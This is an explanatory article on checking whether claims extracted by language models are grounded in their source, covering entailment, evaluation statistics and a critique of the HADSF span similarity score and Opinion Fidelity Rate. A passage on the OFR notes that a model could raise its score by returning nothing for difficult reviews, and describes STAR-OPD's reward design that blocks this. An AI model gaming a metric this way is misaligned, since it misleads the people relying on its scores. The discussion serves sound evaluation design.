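# Measuring whether claims extracted by a language model are grounded in their source: span similarity, entailment and human judgement

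## What does it mean for an extracted claim to be grounded in its source?

Claim extraction turns a passage of prose into a list of short statements that a person or a program can handle one at a time. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a language model receives the whole text and writes simple, self-contained sentences that are faithful to it. For example, annotators drew the claim "Mother Teresa lived in Ireland" from a Wikipedia passage on Mother Teresa.

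Fact-checkers extract claims from long chatbot answers so they can look each one up. *Peerify* (2026) extracts them from peer reviews of scientific papers. Nie and Sun (2025), in *HADSF*, extracted claims from about three million product and restaurant reviews to predict star ratings. Each of those claims was a triple rather than a sentence, made up of an aspect (such as the battery), an opinion about it, and a sentiment.

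Whatever the format, later steps usually work from the claim and not from the original text, so an error made during extraction tends to stay hidden. Models change numbers, drop negations, attribute one person's opinion to another and sometimes make things up. The extraction prompt in *PaperTrail* (2026), a system for questions about scientific papers, forbids outside information and unsupported inferences, but a model can break such a rule. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 copy out a quotation to support each claim it extracted from news articles, and the quotation supported the claim 90% of the time. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extraction methods on the older GPT-4o, with rates from 89% to 99%. Even a 1% error rate would leave 30,000 bad claims in three million reviews with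 one claim each, and that is too many reviews for people to check by hand, which is why there is interest in cheap automatic checks.

An invented product review, two sentences long, is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

> The battery lasted nine hours on the first day. I would not call the speakers loud, but my sister thinks they are fine.

Suppose a model extracts six claims from it:

- "lasted nine hours"
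- "runs for a full working day"
- "lasted five hours"
- "speakers loud"
- "the reviewer finds the speakers fine"
- "bright screen"

### Grounded and true

A claim is grounded in its source when the source's content is enough to establish it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by putting "according to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. Suppose a reviewer wrote that a product's battery lasted nine hours and didn't mention its screen. "According to the review, the battery lasted nine hours" would pass, but "According to the review, the screen is bright" would fail, even if the screen is in fact bright.

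Rashkin and colleagues left factual truth out of their definition because whether a source deserves trust is a separate question. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of answers to clinical questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim fully supported by a medical guideline can be wrong because the guideline is out of date, and that a claim can be medically sound even when its quotation fails to support it.

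Their experiment also shows how much a grounding rate depends on which text counts as the source. They gave fourteen models 222 clinical questions, along with relevant sections of four guidelines, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations alone fully supported only 37.1% of them. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge model search the guideline sections Claude had read for the missing evidence, the figure for the same claims rose to 85.1%. So a grounding rate means little until we choose which passage to judge the claims against. For an extracted claim, the natural choice is the whole passage the model extracted it from.

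Most of the shortfall came from claims that were partly right. For example, Claude advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the attached quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the starting week. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition. They also looked for claims that strengthen a recommendation ("should" becomes "must"), widen the group of patients it covers, or turn an association into a cause. On a strict yes-or-no reading, any one of these errors makes the whole claim ungrounded.

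### What support leaves out

If an extractor returned only "lasted nine hours", its output would be fully supported by the source but would omit everything about the speakers. *Coverage*, the share of the source's relevant information that the claims capture, must therefore be measured separately. Ullrich and colleagues had people grade GPT-4-turbo's output, which scored 0.93 for faithfulness and 0.79 for coverage of the claims that human annotators had written for the same texts.

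*Decontextualization* means that a reader can understand the claim without the passage around it. "Lasted nine hours" fails this test because it doesn't identify the battery. A claim can also look complete but leave out context the reader needs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker could find him opposing regulation of something else and wrongly mark the claim as false. Restoring context can introduce errors too, because the model may get the added names, dates or places wrong. Guan found errors of this kind in 12% of claims.

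*Atomicity* means one fact per claim. It matters for checking because a single verdict can't describe a claim that is half right, such as "the battery lasted nine hours and the screen is bright" when only one part is true. It is less clear how far to split a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and then further, down to "California exists". They found no natural stopping point and left atomicity out of their evaluation. Guan judged 90% of the claims atomic, and the same extractor recovered 81% of the important facts in the reference summaries.

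These qualities vary independently enough that a good score on one is no evidence about the others. A span similarity score, like every other check compared below, at best measures support.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Researchers in natural language processing usually express support as *entailment*, where a source entails a claim if the claim must be true when the source is true. In practice they use a looser standard than logic does, and count a claim as entailed if a person who reads the source would conclude that the claim is most likely true. The label is *contradiction* if the claim conflicts with the source, and *neutral* if the source neither entails nor contradicts it. Assigning one of these three labels to a pair of texts is called natural language inference (NLI).

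*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, built by showing people photo captions and asking them to write new ones. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true caption (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false (contradiction).

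Two sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They are contradictory if they describe the same sinking but can both be true if there were two boats. With extracted claims, it is usually safe to assume a shared subject, since the claim is supposed to be about whatever the source is about. "Lasted five hours" therefore refers to the same battery on the same day, and it contradicts "nine hours".

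A correct judge should answer as follows for the six claims:

| Claim | What the model did | Label | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lasted nine hours" | copied the source | entailment | yes |
| "runs for a full working day" | paraphrased, with an inference | entailment | yes, narrowly |
| "lasted five hours" | changed the number | contradiction | no |
| "speakers loud" | copied the words, lost the negation | contradiction | no |
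| "the reviewer finds the speakers fine" | gave the sister's opinion to the reviewer | neutral | no |
| "bright screen" | invented it | neutral | no |

People will argue about the "full working day" claim because it takes a little arithmetic (nine hours is more than eight) and some background knowledge about how long people work. Rashkin and colleagues count cases like this among the hard ones. In their example, to confirm that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, the reader must add the running times of three films and know that those films make up the trilogy. The battery claim also treats a single day as typical, and an annotator could reasonably object to that. It still seems better to count the claim as grounded, because most readers of the review would draw the inference, but whoever writes the annotation guidelines should settle such cases before anyone starts labelling.

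"Speakers loud" is more troublesome because the two words appear side by side in that order in the review, but the reviewer used them to deny what the claim asserts. Careful extraction keeps the negation inside the opinion. The sample extractions in *SubjQA* (2020), a dataset built from customer reviews, include "not believable" for the characters of a film and "no free" for a hotel's wifi.

In the sister's opinion example, the word "but" hints that the reviewer disagrees with her, but the reviewer doesn't state this outright, so the right label is neutral. A judge who answered "contradiction" would do no harm here, because a grounding check rejects both labels. Mixed claims also need a rule. Under the judging prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a judge should prefer neutral if the source supports only some of the claims in a piece of text.

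### Why similarity is a different relation

Entailment has a direction. "The battery lasted nine hours on the first day" entails "the battery lasted nine hours", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it doesn't specify the day. For a claim to be grounded, the source must entail the claim, not the other way around.

Similarity has no direction, and *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes it as a gradation of meaning rather than a meaning relation in itself. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) organised a competition in which programs predicted human similarity ratings from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (same meaning). The guide for annotators rates "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" as 2, the score for sentences that are not equivalent but share some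 details. This score indicates that the sentences overlap, but not that the birds flew in opposite directions.

To compute similarity, a program first needs numbers. An *embedding* is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model assigns to a token (a word or piece of a word) or to a whole text, so that texts used in similar ways get nearby vectors; "loud" and "noisy", for instance, should end up close together. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors u and v:

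cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it gives 1, because the vectors differ only in length. Swapping u and v doesn't change the result, so it can't be used to tell which text is the source and which is the claim.

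Similarity can also be high when the facts conflict. Guan used embeddings to group claims that state the same fact in different news articles, and notes that "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings. Guan therefore merged two claims only if an NLI model found that each entailed the other. This raised the share of merged pairs that belonged together from 71% to 90%.

### Ways to check a claim, and ways to grade the check

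Researchers use five kinds of check to decide whether a claim is grounded in its source. Embedding similarity compares vectors; Nie and Sun, for example, look for the stretch of the review whose vector is closest to that of the extracted opinion. Text matching looks for the claim's own words in the source. Entailment models are classifiers trained to assign the three NLI labels. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether the source supports the claim. Human annotators read the source and make the same decision. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) reports that word overlap takes little compute but misses synonyms, and that embeddings handle synonyms better but easily give high scores to texts on the same subject that state different facts. It also finds that LLM evaluators most often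 agree best with people. Human judgement remains the standard against which the other methods are measured, though it is slow, expensive and varies from person to person.

Comparing these checks requires a few statistics and a set of claims labelled by people. The six claims about the review, two supported and four unsupported, can serve as an example.

*AUROC* is the chance that a check ranks a random unsupported claim as more suspect than a random supported one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Two supported and four unsupported claims make eight pairs, so a check that orders six of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75.

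AUROC needs only a ranking, but to act on a score, someone has to choose a cutoff and flag every claim below it. The *false positive rate* is the share of supported claims that the check flags. If the only two supported claims are "runs for a full working day" and "lasted nine hours", and the check flags only the first, the rate is 50%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: the share of unsupported claims that a check flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. A check that flags three of four unsupported claims and passes half of the supported ones has a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. Ordinary accuracy can mislead because most claims in real extractions are supported. On 90 supported and 10 unsupported claims, a check that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

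*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 claims, and each calls half of them supported. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.853 on 70 cases.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every claim has the same label. If two annotators each call 95 of 100 claims supported and agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05. Ullrich and colleagues' annotators agreed on 97% of their judgements about decontextualization, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was −0.01.

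## How is the span similarity score computed, and what did its first use find?

The span similarity score comes from HADSF, a system that Nie and Sun built to predict star ratings from reviews. HADSF first lists the aspects it will allow. Llama 3.3 70B condenses a random fifth of the reviews and names the aspects people write about, and it does this five times. A clustering step then merges near-synonyms such as "ambiance" and "atmosphere". The resulting *aspect vocabulary* worked best with 10 or 15 entries.

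A language model, by default the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then reads the reviews one at a time in date order. Its prompt includes the vocabulary and the aspects that the same user or other reviewers of the same item mentioned earlier. From a review of an instrument that "sang beautifully and had a nice feeling", the model extracted two triples with positive sentiment: "sang beautifully" for sound quality and "had a nice feeling" for design.

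Nie and Sun check the aspects and the opinions separately. The *Aspect Drift Rate* (ADR) is the share of extracted aspects that are not in the vocabulary, averaged over reviews. It takes only a lookup, but it measures whether the model kept to the vocabulary, not whether the review supports the aspect. If a reviewer complains about the packaging and "packaging" isn't in the vocabulary, extracting it correctly still counts as drift.

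Nie and Sun compare each opinion with the review itself, because opinions are free text and there is no list to look them up in. They call this span similarity score SemSim.

### Scoring one claim

For an opinion and the review it came from, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Search the review for the opinion, ignoring capital letters. If it is there word for word, return 1 and stop.
2. Count the tokens in the opinion. Call this number L.
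3. List every span of the review that is between L − Δ and L + Δ tokens long. Δ is the length tolerance, which Nie and Sun set to 2.
4. Average the embeddings of the opinion's tokens, and do the same for each span.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the opinion's mean embedding and that of each span.
6. Return the highest of these similarities.

In symbols, with φ(x) for the embedding of a token x, the mean embedding of a text of T tokens is

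ψ(x₁ … x_T) = (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_T)) / T

and the score of an opinion o against a review r is

SemSim(o, r) = max cos(ψ(o), ψ(span)),

where the maximum runs over all the spans from step 3.

Span length is limited because the average of a whole review blends everything the reviewer mentioned, so a three-word opinion would be only weakly similar to it. Taking the maximum makes sense because one supporting passage is enough. Averaging is riskier because changing one word moves the average of several words only a little.

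### A worked example

Take part of the battery review, "the battery lasted nine hours", and the false claim "lasted five hours". Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that each word is one token and that the embeddings are these invented vectors:

| the | battery | lasted | nine | hours | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |

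The claim doesn't appear in the source word for word, so the calculation continues. The claim has three tokens, which add up to (6, 5), and dividing by 3 gives a mean embedding of (2, 1.67). With Δ = 1, the candidates are all spans of two, three or four tokens. There are nine:

| Span | Mean embedding | Cosine with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| the battery | (0.5, 2) | 0.807 |
| battery lasted | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.778 |
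| lasted nine | (2, 1) | 0.973 |
| nine hours | (2.5, 1) | 0.951 |
| the battery lasted | (0.67, 2) | 0.850 |
| battery lasted nine | (1.33, 1.67) | 0.980 |
| **lasted nine hours** | **(2, 1.33)** | **0.994** |
| the battery lasted nine | (1.25, 1.5) | 0.984 |
| battery lasted nine hours | (1.5, 1.75) | 0.986 |

The search finds the right part of the review, but the claim gets a nearly perfect score of 0.994 even though the review contradicts it. The toy vectors exaggerate this somewhat, because almost any two vectors look similar when they have only two dimensions and no negative entries.

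The verbatim rule in step 1 gives a score of 1 to two of the other claims about the same review. "Lasted nine hours" deserves that score, but "speakers loud" has lost its negation. A better embedding model wouldn't help here, since the program assigns the score before computing any embeddings. If the program searches for a run of characters instead of whole words, the opinion "fun" also gets 1 from a review whose author only asked for a refund, because "refund" contains "fun".

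### What the search costs

The candidate spans overlap heavily, so a program that averaged each one from scratch would add the same vectors again and again. *Prefix sums* avoid this. The program embeds the source's tokens once and stores running totals: P₀ is zero, P₁ is the first token's vector, P₂ is the sum of the first two, and so on. One subtraction and one division then give the mean of any span from token s to token e:

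mean = (P_e − P_{s−1}) / (e − s + 1)

In the example, the running totals are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 4), (2, 6), (5, 6) and (7, 8). "Lasted nine hours" covers tokens 3 to 5, so its sum is (7, 8) − (1, 4) = (6, 4) and its mean is (2, 1.33), as in the table. A program can skip the division because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

A source of m tokens has (2Δ + 1)(m − L + 1) spans if the shortest allowed span has at least one token and the longest fits inside the source. With Δ = 2, a three-token opinion and a 90-token review give 5 × 88 = 440 spans. If each embedding has 768 entries, the cosines take roughly 700,000 multiplications, or a few milliseconds at most. Prefix sums save little computation for an opinion this short, because each span has only a few vectors to add, but they save a lot for a 25-token claim. The lengths of the span vectors don't depend on the claim,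 so a program can reuse them when it checks several claims of similar length against the same source.

All this assumes that every token in the source has one fixed vector. Static embeddings meet this condition because they give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. A contextual model, whose vectors depend on the surrounding words, also meets it if the program runs it once on the whole review. Running the model separately on each span would take 440 runs for a single opinion, and the check would need much more computation. Nie and Sun's formula embeds the tokens first and then averages their vectors, which is consistent with either static embeddings or a single contextual run, but their paper doesn't name the embedding model.

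That gap makes the published scores hard to interpret, partly because of the verbatim rule. With static embeddings and a tokenizer that ignores capital letters, a copied opinion would score 1 even without the rule, because the claim and the matching span would have identical vectors. With contextual embeddings, the same words would get slightly different vectors in the claim than in the full review, so the copy would normally score below 1. The rule would then create a jump in scores between an exact copy, which would get 1, and a copy that differs by one harmless word, which would get whatever score the model produces.

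### Inputs the formula doesn't cover

Some inputs have no score under the formula, so anyone who implements it has to choose what to do with them.

A review can be shorter than the shortest allowed span. If a model extracts a six-token opinion from the two-token review "Love it", then with Δ = 2 the shortest candidate span would be four tokens long, so there is nothing to compare. This can easily happen, since the Amazon data contains enough reviews of ten words or fewer for Nie and Sun to report separate results on them. A long opinion from a tiny review is also quite likely to be invented, so leaving it out of the average would hide the errors the check is meant to catch. It would be better to flag the opinion, or at least to compare it with the whole review.

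Very short opinions cause a smaller problem. For a one-token opinion such as "great", L − Δ is −1, so the program should start from spans of one token. An empty opinion has no mean embedding, but the verbatim rule would give it a perfect score of 1 unless the program rejects it first, because most programming languages treat every text as containing the empty string.

### From single scores to the Opinion Fidelity Rate

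To get one number for a whole set of extractions, Nie and Sun average the scores within each review and then average those results across reviews. They call this the *Opinion Fidelity Rate* (OFR):

OFR = (1/N) Σ_reviews [ (1/n) Σ_opinions SemSim(o, r) ]

N is the number of reviews, and n is the number of triples that the model extracted from a given review. Each review has the same weight, however many opinions it yields. Suppose one review yields a single opinion that scores 0.6, and another yields nine that each score 1. The OFR is then 0.8, although the mean over the ten opinions is 0.96.

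Despite its name, the OFR isn't a rate of anything. The formula has no cutoff and never counts an opinion as right or wrong, so an OFR of 0.9 doesn't mean that the reviews support 90% of the opinions. It helps to separate the copied opinions from the rest. If every review yields the same number of opinions, a share v of them are exact copies, and the others score m on average, then

OFR = v + (1 − v)m

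An OFR of 0.9 could come from a model that copies half its opinions from the source and scores 0.8 on the rest, or from one that copies three quarters and scores 0.6 on the rest. The 0.6 might reflect loose paraphrases or invented opinions.

The OFR is also undefined when a review yields no triples, because n is then zero. Skipping such reviews would let a model raise its OFR by returning nothing whenever a review is difficult. Sun, Ma and Yu (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *STAR-OPD*, where they trained a small model to extract opinions from shopping reviews. Part of the training reward was the share of extracted items whose target (the product or product part under discussion) was grounded in the review. They set this part to zero for an empty output so that the model couldn't avoid the penalty for invented targets by extracting nothing. Reports of an OFR should at least include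 the number of reviews that yielded no triples.

### The scores of ten models

Nie and Sun used three datasets with about 2.9 million reviews in total: Amazon reviews of musical instruments, Amazon reviews of industrial and scientific products, and Yelp reviews of restaurants. They compared ten open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, all of them old by now. Eight were ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The other two were versions of Llama and Qwen that had received further training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. With Δ = 2, the OFRs were:

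| Model | Musical | Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.7256 | 0.7201 | 0.9449 |
| Llama 8B | 0.9121 | 0.8770 | 0.9892 |
| Llama 70B | 0.9852 | 0.9828 | 0.9896 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.9007 | 0.9284 | 0.9276 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.7273 | 0.7727 | 0.9450 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9199 | 0.9161 | 0.9515 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.9153 | 0.9361 | 0.9555 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.9667 | 0.9782 | 0.9904 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.8480 | 0.8485 | 0.8743 |
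| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.9289 | 0.9366 | 0.9305 |

The largest model in each family has the highest scores, which could be because the OFR tracks the quality of extraction or because larger models are simply better at copying. If Llama 70B's paraphrased opinions on the musical instrument reviews scored 0.8 on average, it would have had to copy about 93% of its opinions word for word to reach its overall score of 0.9852. At the top of the scale, then, the OFR may mostly measure copying. The published results don't include the share of copied opinions, which would have been easy to report and would show whether this is the case.

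Among the smallest models, Qwen 1.5B oddly beats Qwen 3B by a wide margin on both Amazon datasets. The smaller model may invent less, but it seems at least as likely that it copies more.

Llama 3B scores about 0.72 on the Amazon reviews and 0.94 on Yelp, and Qwen 3B's score rises similarly. Part of the rise could come from review length rather than better extraction, because the score is a maximum over spans and longer reviews contain more of them. Yelp reviews average about 90 words, compared with 43 for musical instruments and 35 for industrial products. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 1.5B scores no higher on Yelp than on industrial products.

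Nie and Sun also tested four prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with and without worked examples and *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain of thought lowered the ADR, so the models kept more closely to the list of aspects, but it also tended to lower the OFR, most clearly on the two Amazon datasets. The best compromise was the 70B model with both worked examples and chain of thought, which had the lowest ADR and still a high OFR.

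Nie and Sun think the lower OFR means that chain of thought makes models speculate about opinions. They may be right, but a model that has just restated a review in its own words may also paraphrase more in its answer, and faithful paraphrases also lower the OFR. Nie and Sun aren't consistent on this point either, since in their appendix they credit chain of thought with reducing harmful hallucinations. Someone would have to read a sample of the low-scoring opinions to find out which explanation is correct.

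The results for the two R1-distilled models are inconclusive. Both had a lower ADR than the ordinary model of the same family and size on every dataset. The distilled Llama also had a lower OFR on all three datasets, but the distilled Qwen's OFR was slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart's on the Amazon reviews and lower only on Yelp.

### Fidelity and rating error

Nie and Sun also tested whether more faithful extraction leads to better rating predictions. They gave each model's triples to three rating predictors (EFM, ANR and TGNN) and measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. They concluded that the relationship is non-monotonic, so more faithful extraction doesn't always reduce the error. Predictions were often good with mild hallucination and worse with very low hallucination. They suggest that some paraphrasing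 helps because triples that stick too closely to the reviewer's words cover less.

Their published figures allow a rough test. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). If higher fidelity reliably reduced error, the correlation between OFR and error across the ten models would be close to −1. The actual values are:

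| Predictor | Musical | Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFM | −0.14 | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| ANR | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.41 |
| TGNN | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.43 |

With only ten models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only EFM on Yelp passes that threshold. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time, so it is weak evidence. All three correlations on Yelp do have the sign we would expect if fidelity helps.

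Weak correlations can occur when OFR and error are unrelated, but also when error is lowest at intermediate OFR, as Nie and Sun describe. One way to distinguish these cases is to sort the ten models by OFR and compare the average error of the lowest three, the middle four and the highest three. On the two Amazon datasets, the middle group has the lowest error with all three predictors, which supports their reading. On Yelp, it has the lowest error only with ANR, and by a very small margin.

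Still, the pattern on Amazon depends on very few models. The group with the highest OFR there consists of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and the distilled Qwen 14B, and the two Qwen models account for most of its poor results. Llama 70B has the highest OFR on both datasets, yet its error always ranks between third and fifth lowest out of ten. If extreme fidelity were harmful in itself, it should harm Llama 70B most. The models also differ in size, family and training, any of which could affect the error independently of fidelity.

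The differences in error are also often tiny. With ANR on Yelp, the best of the ten models has an error of 1.3956 and the worst 1.4043, or typical errors of 1.181 and 1.185 stars after taking square roots. The widest relative gap, for EFM on industrial products, is about 7%. Nie and Sun averaged each result over five runs but don't report how much the runs varied, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gaps are real.

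Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of grounding, because a star rating mostly reflects how pleased the reviewer was overall. If a model reads a five-star review and invents the opinion "great sound", the invented opinion will still help to predict the five stars.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

The OFR looks only at the opinion text. Nie and Sun's appendix contains an extraction that shows how much this leaves out. The reviewer calls a laptop fast and light, but complains about its short battery life and its rather high price. Llama 3.2 3B extracted three triples:

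| Aspect | Opinion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| price | "Good quality for price" | 1 |
| performance | "incredibly fast" | 1 |
| price | "and the price feels a bit high" | 0 |

The reviewer never said the laptop was good quality for its price. Nie and Sun present this as a hallucination and attribute it to badly chosen examples in the prompt. The other two opinions are exact copies, so each scores 1. If the invented one scored 0.7, the average for the review would still be 0.9, about the same as Llama 8B's average on musical instruments.

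The sentiment for the high price also looks wrong. It is 0, whereas another extraction in the appendix gives a complaint −1. The model left out both the low weight and the short battery life, although the battery is the reviewer's first complaint. Neither the sentiment nor the omissions affect the OFR.

The ADR also doesn't count a wrong aspect as drift if the aspect is on the list. Sun and colleagues give the example of a handbag whose zipper got stuck on the second day. One model they tested extracted "got stuck" correctly but filed it under ease of use instead of hardware quality. Another filed it under hardware quality but said the handle got stuck. Because both models copied the opinion from the review and chose an aspect from the allowed list, extractions like these would get a perfect span similarity score in HADSF and count as no drift.

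Mistakes of this kind can be very common. Sun and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on a set of deliberately difficult reviews. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The model scored 91.0% when only the target had to be right, 50.6% when the aspect also had to be right, 42.5% when the sentiment was added, and 40.0% when the opinion text was added. The opinion text, which is the only part the OFR checks, was added last and lowered the score by only 2.5 points. HADSF would probably make fewer aspect errors than this, because it chooses from a much shorter list than the test's, which had up to 42 categories. Wrong sentiments were less frequent, but in a separate test of another small model, 8.1% of the correctly identified pairs of target and aspect had the wrong sentiment.

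The usual way to score triples is much stricter. *MASTE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a triple as correct only if its aspect, opinion and sentiment all exactly match those of a reference triple. Under this rule, GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt had an F1 of only 35% on one set of restaurant reviews. Some of those failures are harmless, such as returning "very clean" when the reference says "clean", and a similarity score sensibly gives credit for such near matches. But exact matching does catch wrong aspects and sentiments, and it penalises omissions.

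Hong and colleagues also use verbatim matching in their extraction system, to discard any aspect or opinion that doesn't appear in the sentence. The system then checks the sentence again and corrects sentiments that conflict with a negation or a contrast. Their instructions for shortening opinions allow the model to drop "very" from "very clean", but not to drop "not" from "not bad". A span similarity score would not catch that second error, because "bad" is also an exact copy of the reviewer's text.

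The OFR has a great advantage over exact matching because it needs no reference triples, which would be impractical to produce for 2.9 million reviews. Nie and Sun didn't compare their score with human judgements or with an entailment model, though a few hundred labelled opinions would have been enough to test whether low scores identify unsupported ones. Their evidence for the score is the rating errors and a few worked cases. They recommend that teams set thresholds on the ADR and the OFR before relying on an extraction system, but they don't suggest any values.

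## What does averaging token embeddings keep, and what does it lose?

Averaging keeps what the tokens of a text have in common and dilutes what only one token contributes. Most words in a loudspeaker review relate to sound or electronics, so their average does too. A single "not" reverses the meaning but barely moves the average, because it is one vector among many.

### Exact losses in a toy model

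Suppose that every word is one token and that the embeddings are *orthonormal*, meaning that each vector has length 1 and the vectors of any two different words are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. The mean embedding of a text then records only which words the text contains and in what proportions.

Take a text of T different words. The sum of their vectors has length √T, and the dot product of two such sums is the number of words the texts share. Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can use sums instead of means. Four edits then have exact scores:

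- **Replacing one word.** The texts share T − 1 words and both sums have length √T, so the cosine is (T − 1)/T.
- **Inserting "not".** The texts share T words, and the sums have lengths √T and √(T + 1), so the cosine is √(T/(T + 1)).
- **Paraphrasing with no shared words.** The cosine is 0.
- **Reordering the words.** The sum doesn't change, so the cosine is 1.

| Edit | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
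|---|---|---|---|
| reorder the words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| insert "not" | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| replace one word | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| paraphrase with new words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faithful paraphrase gets the lowest score, which is close to the opposite of what a grounding check needs. In a long text of T tokens, inserting a word lowers the score by about 1/(2T) and replacing one lowers it by 1/T, so negating a sentence by inserting "not" lowers the score only half as much as replacing one of its words with a synonym.

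Real encoders (models that turn a whole text into one vector) can behave in much the same way. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used an encoder called SONAR to embed a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The toy model predicts the same order, even though it takes no account of what the words mean. If we treat all 44 words as different, it gives 0.978 for two inserted words and 0.989 for one.

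The toy model scores paraphrases too low, since real embeddings place related words near each other. If the new word has a cosine of s with the word it replaces, the score after one replacement is 1 − (1 − s)/T. This raises the scores of synonyms, but also of wrong numbers and opposites, because people use "nine" and "five", or "loud" and "quiet", in similar sentences. If "nine" and "five" have a cosine of 0.8, "lasted five hours" scores 0.93 against "lasted nine hours". A faithful three-word paraphrase in which each word has a cosine of 0.6 with its counterpart scores only 0.6.

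### Word order and swapped roles

With fixed word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same mean, because word order doesn't change the sum. Contextual models can produce different means for the two sentences, because they give "dog" a different vector in each.

Some of this information survives averaging. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, trained a small network to recognise a sentence's phrase structure from its averaged token vectors. This worked very well for BERT and Electra, two older language models, but not for DeBERTa. Even the vector of one random token was often enough, so each token carries a good deal of its sentence's context. Nastase and Merlo argue that cosine similarity misses phrase structure because the information lies in weighted combinations of many dimensions, while cosine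 treats each dimension separately.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether similarity reflects who did what. They wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", made four variants of each, and compared the variants with the original in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. About 120 people also rated the similarity of some of the pairs. The toy cosines in this table follow from counting shared words:

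| Variant | Same meaning? | Toy cosine | Rank in all four models | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | no | 1 | 1 | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | yes | 0.88 | 2 | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | yes | 0.57 | 3 | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | no | 0.50 | 4 | low |

All four models ranked the variants in the same order as word counting does. People rated the two faithful variants well above the two reversed ones, with no reliable difference within either pair. Denning and colleagues took most of their vectors from a single token, but averaging over tokens gave qualitatively the same results.

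The models captured the roles to some extent. In BERT, some attention heads (components that determine how much each word draws on the others) reliably distinguished the person acting from the person acted on, but this had little effect on overall similarity. All four models are old and were trained only to predict words, so an encoder trained for similarity may do better.

A mean discards how the token vectors spread out around it, so two quite different sets of vectors can have nearly the same mean. There is some evidence that this happens less in encoders trained to place related texts together and unrelated ones apart. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured it with a score from 0 to 1, which is high when two texts have similar means but differently spread tokens. Over random pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base,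 an encoder built from BERT with this kind of training. Seven of the eight trained encoders scored lower than the models they started from.

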